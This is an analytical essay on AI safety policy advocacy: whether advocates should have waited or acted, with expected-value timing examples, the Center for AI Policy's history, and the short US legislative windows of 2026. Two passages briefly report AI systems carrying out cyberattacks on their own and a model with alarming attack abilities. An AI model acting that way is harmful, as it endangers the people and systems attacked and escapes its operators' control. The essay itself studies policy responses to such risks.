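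A related complaint was that people asked for "low-risk" policies, when the risk depends at least as much on who proposes a policy, to whom, and how as on the policy itself. A large reform that already works in another country may be safer to suggest than a small untested one. A researcher who mentions an idea to a civil servant is unlikely to do much harm, since governments hear far more suggestions than they can follow. This point is persuasive for researchers without a public platform, but less so for someone organizing a national campaign.

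The option-value argument had a similar weakness. Michael Aird reported fairly often hearing people argue that an irreversible step should wait because they could always take it later (MichaelA, 2023, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*). But reversibility is a matter of degree. The effects of a poor meeting with a minister may fade, and a later apology may partly repair the damage. Waiting can also lose the chance to meet, if the minister changes jobs or makes up his mind.

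Critics also thought deferring to experienced people favored insiders. They complained that funders seemed to want new policy projects to be led by very senior people they already knew well, perhaps with 20 years' experience. Policy workers replied that senior people often bring political baggage, while junior ones attract less attention. Anonymous vetoes made the problem worse, because applicants who don't know the objection can't answer it or change their plans.

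80,000 Hours worried that its most cautious readers would be the most likely to hold back, and the same concern applied to talks. At a 2018 conference in London, speakers on accidental harm tried to correct for this by telling their audience that attending was a good sign, because people who had come to learn how to avoid doing damage were probably not the ones who most needed to stop.

### Limits the advice set for itself

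80,000 Hours tried to prevent people from overusing this advice. It says that colleagues' belief that a project will do harm is a strong reason to stop, but their belief that it won't achieve much is not, and that an uninformed person's disagreement usually isn't worth worrying about. It also warns against perfectionism and leaving a gap unfilled while waiting for someone better. It accepts that emergencies such as COVID-19 can justify acting without a year of training, and it suggests that people who already have the training and contacts should consider taking on the risky projects that others should avoid.

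Its rule about a significant minority is stricter than a majority vote but much looser than giving everyone a veto. Suppose five people each judge a project correctly 84% of the time, independently, and two objections are enough to stop it. A good project then goes ahead 82% of the time, and a bad one about 0.3% of the time. The good project would go ahead 97% of the time under a majority vote and 42% of the time if any one person could block it.

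Schubert and Garfinkel also acknowledged that a sufficiently valuable step may be worth taking even if it is irreversible, and that keeping options open matters less if the best opportunities are brief. Muehlhauser called his own advice tentative and hoped that some people would follow quite different strategies while taking care not to cause accidental harm.

### A newcomer's meeting with a minister

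These safeguards make sense if the norm was to consult before acting, but they would have little purpose if the norm was not to act. The difference matters a lot in the following hypothetical case. A graduate student who has never worked in policy has written a popular article about the dangers of advanced AI. A minister's adviser reads it on Monday and offers her half an hour with the minister on Thursday.

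If she follows a norm of not acting, she declines. She avoids making a bad impression, but the minister may give the half hour to someone who knows less or has something to sell.

Under a norm of consulting first, she spends Tuesday calling people who know the subject and the department. One of them may have met the minister and can tell her what he misunderstood. Others may persuade her to explain the problem without asking for a law, since she doesn't know which law would help, and to avoid talk of winning a race. They may also suggest bringing an experienced colleague. If several of them think the meeting would do real harm, she can offer to send someone else.

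The unilateralist's curse is weaker here because nobody offered the other advocates this meeting, but they may still know of a danger she has overlooked.

Suppose the meeting, without advice, has a 50% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 20 units of harm, and otherwise has no effect. Its expected value is 1. If the phone calls halve the chance of harm, the expected value rises to 3. Consulting is worth it unless the delay gives her more than a two-thirds chance of losing the meeting, which is unlikely if she needs only a day.

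The case is harder if she doesn't know whom to call. 80,000 Hours says that people who struggle to build the necessary network may do better to stick to safer problems and methods. It also advises spending one to three years in a field before taking on high-stakes work, and by that advice she should decline, or at least let someone else lead. An insider can consult five colleagues over lunch and still go to the meeting on Thursday, but a norm of consulting first may keep an outsider from acting unless someone experienced is willing to call her back by Wednesday.

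## Whether waiting cost valuable time

A graduate student who declines a meeting because nobody called her back loses half an hour with a minister. Critics of the early caution about AI policy think the whole field lost years in much the same way. Their reply to the argument for holding back has four premises:

1. Policy windows close, and advocates who let one pass may not get another.
2. Somebody else fills an empty field, above all the industry that a law would regulate.
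3. People learn advocacy only by practicing it, so waiting doesn't make them any better at it.
4. AI progress shortens the time in which a law could still prevent harm.

Each premise strengthens the case against waiting, but none proves that waiting was wrong, because a clumsy first attempt may still do more harm than a delay.

### A timing example

In an invented example, a good law is worth 100 and a botched attempt costs 60. Advocates who act now succeed with probability 0.6, so acting now has an expected value of

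0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36.

If they spend some time preparing, their chance of success rises to 0.8, and the expected value becomes

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68.

The advocates get the 68 only if the window is still open when they are ready, and otherwise they get nothing. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance that the window is still open is more than 36/68, or 53%. If the window has a 20% chance of closing for good each year, it has a 64% chance of being open after two years and a 51% chance after three, so waiting is better if preparation takes two years but not if it takes three.

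The answer changes a lot with the damage a botched attempt does.

| Cost of a botched attempt | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if the window stays open | Chance of an open window that makes waiting better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 | Above 75% |
| 30 | 48 | 74 | Above 65% |
| 60 | 36 | 68 | Above 53% |
| 100 | 20 | 60 | Above 33% |
| 150 | 0 | 50 | Any chance at all |

The top of the table covers the case where legislators forget a failed bill within a year, and the bottom covers a lasting backlash.

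The result also depends on the other three premises. If the window closes because someone careless has passed a bad law, waiting could end in a loss instead of nothing. If people learn little while they wait, their chance of success might rise only to 0.65. And if AI is advancing quickly, a good law that arrives late might be worth 80 instead of 100. The example also assumes that advocates get only one attempt, although Scott Wiener failed with SB 1047 and tried again the next year with SB 53.

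| Change to the example | Chance of an open window that makes waiting better |
|---|---|
| No change | Above 53% |
| A closed window brings an expected loss of 30 | Above 67% |
| A late law is worth 80 | Above 69% |
| Waiting raises the chance of success only to 0.65 | Above 82% |
| Advocates who fail now can try again later, as well prepared as if they had waited | Above 88% |

If waiting teaches people little and a late law is also worth less, waiting is worth only 31 even when the window is certain to stay open, which is less than acting now is worth. The third and fourth premises, if true, are therefore enough to show that acting now is better, without the first.

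### Who was ready in 2023

In 2023, as public interest in AI surged, a longtime follower of AI safety asked online why the field had so little to offer a wider audience. People had worried about the subject for about twenty years but had produced few simple explanations, trained few people to talk to journalists and built few political contacts. The questioner admitted that this was much easier to see in hindsight.

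The delay in working on policy was partly due to a mistaken forecast. In the early 2000s, many people who worried about AI expected a small group with a clever idea to build a powerful system suddenly, perhaps in a basement. Policy could do little about that, so they concentrated on technical research. By the time large companies were clearly in the lead, that focus had become a habit.

The field also had very few people. A researcher who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute recalled a discussion there around 2019 about the growing hostility between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. The researcher expected a public quarrel once AI became a mainstream worry, and suggested joint conferences and papers to prevent it, but nobody had time. Senior colleagues were busy with work such as Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, which some United Nations officials later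 read. Any loss from waiting therefore depends on how much more valuable advocacy would have been than the work people did instead.

Others denied that the field had been unprepared. One person who moved to Washington in early 2022 knew 10 to 20 people there who worked mainly on AI policy, and had met about 100. Most had started before 2022. This person counted restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips among the successes. The United States announced the first broad restrictions in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so advocates don't always need a surge of public attention. But many officials wanted the restrictions for military and commercial reasons, and nobody has shown how much people worried about AI catastrophe contributed.

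The field had contacts but few finished proposals. A safety researcher at an AI company said he had expected advocates' requests to grow gradually as more people became convinced, and that with more warning he would have wanted ambitious requests ready. Congress was no further along. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework in September 2023, and four other senators published a two-page framework in April 2024. The second framework did not become a bill until that December.

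### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was one attempt to make up for lost time. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and tried to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported in 2025 that, with an average of about six full-time staff, it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and 20 events.

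In April 2024 the center published a model bill, which it revised a year later to appeal more to Republicans. The revised version required private audits of the most advanced systems. A small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release if it found them inadequate. The center also persuaded three offices to strengthen their own bills, though none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress.

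Meetings are evidence of effort rather than influence. His most useful observation is that many of the aides he met "had simply never heard" that AI could pose catastrophic risks. Someone had to tell them eventually, and almost nobody was trying to before 2023.

The center closed in 2025. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue of its newsletter, Kraus attributed the closure to a lack of funding. A former employee later wrote that the center had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and that two founding members had left early amid disagreements about direction. People who knew the funders thought these failings had mattered more to them than any general dislike of advocacy. But none of the people the former employee consulted thought the center had done more harm than good.

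A group that started with no political experience met congressional offices hundreds of times without any known disaster, which is modest evidence against the stronger warnings about beginners. The evidence is limited because an aide who decides never to meet such people again rarely says so, and the people consulted were mostly sympathetic.

The center's history also partly supports the premise about practice. It reached its full staff of ten in January 2025 and announced within months that it might have to close, so donors had paid for people to learn the work and then lost most of the benefit. But Green-Lowe also wanted to hire experienced lobbyists through professional recruiters, at a cost of about 20% of each salary. If that works, a field can hire people with much of the skill when it needs them, though relationships are harder to acquire this way. He had hoped that the aides he knew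 would call the center after an alarming event, but the center closed about a year before one happened.

### Researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe thought the center's problem was part of a larger one, and urged donors to spend more on advocacy and less on research. He estimated that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in 2025, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

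He got these numbers from organizations' websites and people's LinkedIn pages. He counted people with titles like "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers and people with titles like "communications director" as advocates, and he divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out government employees, technical researchers and most professors, as well as his own staff, who he expected would soon need other jobs. Some organizations prefer not to draw attention to their work on AI risk, so he didn't publish the list, and outsiders can't easily check his judgments.

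Some researchers also brief officials, so counting job titles understates the amount of advocacy. To account for this, Green-Lowe assumed that every researcher spent a tenth of the week on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional advocate. The ratio fell only to about 2.8.

He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site, who are useful only if there are enough carpenters to follow their plans. But a high ratio of researchers to advocates doesn't by itself show that a field has too many researchers. The gain from a different balance depends on how much each kind of work matters. If both matter equally, so that the field's influence is the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the number of advocates, dividing the same 258 people evenly would increase its influence by about 22%. If advocates matter twice as much, so that influence is the cube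 root of the product of the number of researchers and the square of the number of advocates, the best division is two advocates for each researcher, and the gain is about 59%. Both figures assume that researchers would make equally good advocates, which many would not.

Green-Lowe also counted 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, more than five times his total for AI governance advocates. He accepted that most of them would have had their jobs anyway, because those companies also lobby about copyright, privacy and electricity. This weakens the second premise as an explanation of why industry arrived, since industry did not need an empty field to draw it in. The premise is stronger as a claim that officials heard mostly from one side. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings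 on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society groups.

### Political will and the value of being told

By mid-2026, the head of a French think tank argued that the main obstacle had become a lack of political will, not a lack of research. He pointed out that companies were not using safety measures that researchers had already described. In one set of ratings, the best company scored 35%, while a company that adopted every good practice found in the industry would have scored 59%. More research would not close that gap if companies had no reason to act on it.

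He estimated that at least a third of the policymakers he had met in international forums had never had a serious conversation about advanced AI. Alfour (2026), who started a campaign to warn legislators directly about extinction, makes a similar complaint in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. He thinks most policy organizations worry about looking respectable because they act as if they had to overcome disagreement, when most legislators have never heard the argument at all.

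If Alfour is right, much of the early caution protected a reputation that advocates did not yet have with most legislators. But a bad impression is easiest to make in a first conversation. Both men run organizations that do this kind of work, as the think tank's head acknowledged, so they have reason to think it important. Neither has compared legislators who received early warnings with similar legislators who didn't.

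Some of the think tank head's own evidence suggests that events may matter more than advocates' meetings. He thought that Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming cyberattack abilities, and the White House meeting that followed might have raised political awareness more than every civil society group combined. If so, advocates lost less by starting late, because the abilities of AI systems eventually drew political attention anyway.

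He still rejected waiting for such events. In his meetings after Mythos, officials took cyberattacks more seriously but didn't go on to worry about losing control of AI, and some asked whether it was all hype. An alarming event leads to a good law only if people already understand what it means and someone has a proposal ready. This is a plausible reason to prepare early, though it supports teaching officials and drafting bills more clearly than pressing for an immediate vote.

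### Did the first window open too soon?

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that advocates moved too fast after ChatGPT, not too slowly. The policy window opened in late 2022, before most of the harms they wanted to prevent had occurred, so they had to ask legislators to regulate systems that did not exist yet. He sees two disadvantages in that.

First, advocates had to describe frightening possibilities to justify strict rules. They usually added that any one disaster was unlikely, but busy officials remembered only the disaster. Leicht's example is the fear that AI would help people make biological weapons. Some officials thought this was more urgent than the evidence justified. When later studies found little danger from the models of the time, advocates who had emphasized the risk lost credibility.

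The other was political. Companies would feel the cost of a preventive law at once, while the public would notice no benefit for years, if ever, which makes such laws unpopular and easy to oppose. Leicht thought the fights of 2023 and 2024 had left safety advocates with organized opponents and awkward allies, and had probably not made a comprehensive law by 2028 much more likely.

Green-Lowe answered that advocates had no safe alternative. If they had warned of catastrophe for years without proposing a law, critics would have called them insincere. If they had kept quiet, people would later have asked why they hid the danger. He also thought that companies would oppose a serious bill whenever it appeared, and that advocates had therefore revealed the opposition rather than created it. In the timing example, Green-Lowe thinks a botched attempt does very little harm, while Leicht thinks it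 does a great deal. The California record gives each view some support, because the veto was followed by a narrower law within a year, but also by an industry campaign.

Leicht thought advocates should have used the first window to build institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which provoked less opposition and could give trusted advice once the dangers were clearer. Building such institutions is also a form of early entry. His advice has held up fairly well, because the American and British institutes survived under new names after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

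He admitted that his argument would be weaker if AI advanced in sudden jumps, with no moderate harms to serve as a warning. He thought that people who expected this, and who believed 2023 might be their only chance, should have pushed even harder.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 essay, criticizes the field for both silence and haste. For years, specialists preferred private meetings with officials and executives to public campaigning. The essay argues that this left a vacuum for industry lobbyists and populist politicians to fill. But it accepts that the secrecy had a sensible purpose, because Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned about the dangers of AI, helped inspire OpenAI.

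When specialists did raise the alarm publicly, they had no broad coalition that could turn fear into ordinary political action. The essay suggests that one foreseeable result was the attack of 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI. One attack is very weak evidence about the effects of a decade of strategy, and the essay notes that decades of alarming climate messages have not produced comparable violence against oil executives.

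The essay recommends recruiting people who worry about jobs, children and surveillance before expecting them to care about extinction. Leicht told Transformer that he feared such a coalition would drop extinction from its demands. Coalitions take time to build, so the essay's complaint is about what advocates did in the years before 2023 as well as what they said afterward.

### How windows opened and closed in 2026

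Events in 2026 are a better test of the first premise than arguments about 2023. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order asking developers for voluntary access to their models, the Commerce Department restricted all access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version Anthropic had released publicly. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic promised to look for security risks and work with the government on later releases. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* describes this as the government forcing a company to change its safety practices. A year earlier, no advocate had come close to persuading the same administration to do that.

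Congressional attention to AI peaked in September. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* connects this to attacks that AI systems had carried out on their own. On 9 September, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. The next day, Semafor reported that Representative Ro Khanna wanted new models certified and a new federal agency to oversee them.

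The window lasted about three weeks.

| Date in September 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | OpenAI declares the policy window open "for now" |
| 15 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal press leaders for a vote on their AI bill |
| 16 | Reporters judge the chance to act before the elections almost gone |
| 17 | Eleven AI bills have cleared House committees over the summer, but none has reached the floor |
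| 29 | Bipartisan talks in the Senate stall |

Solender reported the senators' request (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On the same day, Roll Call explained that agreement was hard to reach while Trump opposed regulation (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Everett and Gold found only a few senators still trying (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026), and doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Saxena counted the House bills (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

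This supports the claim that windows are short. It gives less support to the claim that preparation would have been enough, because Congress had plenty of bills that autumn but lacked a president willing to sign one and enough time before an election.

The opportunity to legislate also returned quickly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) reported that Congress had three serious frontier AI bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and one, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. None would preempt stronger state laws.

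These bills are similar in substance to the proposal that the Center for AI Policy published in 2024 and presented in hundreds of meetings. Some of those meetings may have helped, or legislators who had never met the center may have reached the same conclusion after Mythos. The first explanation would mean that the center's early advocacy succeeded after it had run out of money, and the second would mean that it could have waited. Interviews with the bills' drafters might show which is right.

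### What earlier advocacy could have won

A binding federal law on frontier models was probably out of reach in 2023 and 2024, even with better preparation. Kraus lists eight AI bills, most or all of them bipartisan, that the center endorsed but Congress failed to pass. Several proposed much less than a licensing system, such as voluntary standards for outside testing. Between December 2023 and the center's closure in 2025, Congress did pass narrower AI measures, including programs in the annual defense bills and a law against publishing intimate images without consent. More advocates might have helped slightly, but they would have faced the same crowded legislative calendar.

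A small law on synthetic DNA is a more plausible example of something lost by waiting. A 2024 bill would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories to check who was ordering DNA that might be used in a weapon. Green-Lowe considered it relatively uncontroversial, yet his center was the only organization that publicly endorsed it. With several endorsements, it might have been included in a larger bill. In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders, and Lehane supported it on behalf of OpenAI. Even if that measure works in California, it came two years later, and buyers elsewhere could still use suppliers outside the state.

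Earlier advocacy might also have given government more capacity to judge dangerous models. The June restrictions began and ended within three weeks, which looks more like improvisation than a settled procedure. Lawfare argued afterward that the administration still needed more technical staff and a standard way to evaluate models, and that it had time to get them before the next surprise. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was still proposing to put existing federal AI programs into law. In 2023, both parties were curious about AI and the industry was not yet spending heavily on elections. Funding and a legal mandate for a testing institute would have been a modest request then, and one that both Leicht and his critics could have supported.

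It is less clear that advocates missed a chance to regulate the companies while they were weaker. The companies did grow richer, and some of their leaders and investors paid for a national campaign against state laws. Green-Lowe feared that companies would become too important to the economy and the armed forces for any government to control. But by September 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, was asking for mandatory federal rules and supporting state bills it had previously declined to endorse. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in what models could do. A company can safely praise regulation in general, so how OpenAI acts when one of the December bills comes to a vote will be better evidence of its position. For now, the record suggests that growing danger made strict rules more acceptable at least as fast as the companies' growing wealth made them harder to pass.

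The remaining possible loss is the years that passed without legal protection. Green-Lowe estimated in May 2025 that even a bill with massive support would not change companies' behavior until about October 2027, because Congress would have to pass it and an agency would then have to hire staff and write rules. The states have moved at a similar pace. California's SB 53 took effect 23 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047. A law that takes effect two years late can be just as strong and still do nothing about the models that companies released in the meantime. How much that matters depends on how dangerous those models were and whether the law would have changed how companies behaved. The cyberattacks of 2026 suggest that there was some loss, but a reporting law like SB 53 might have revealed such incidents sooner without preventing them.

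In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (January 2026), Leicht correctly predicted deadlock before the midterm elections. He expected a short window for passing legislation once the new Congress met, closing around late 2027 as presidential candidates began to campaign on AI and lost interest in compromise. Green-Lowe estimates that Congress needs at least six to nine months to pass even a bill with passionate support from both parties. If both are right, a bill has to start moving through Congress within the first few months of 2027, and advocates who begin work only then will mostly have to choose among other people's drafts.
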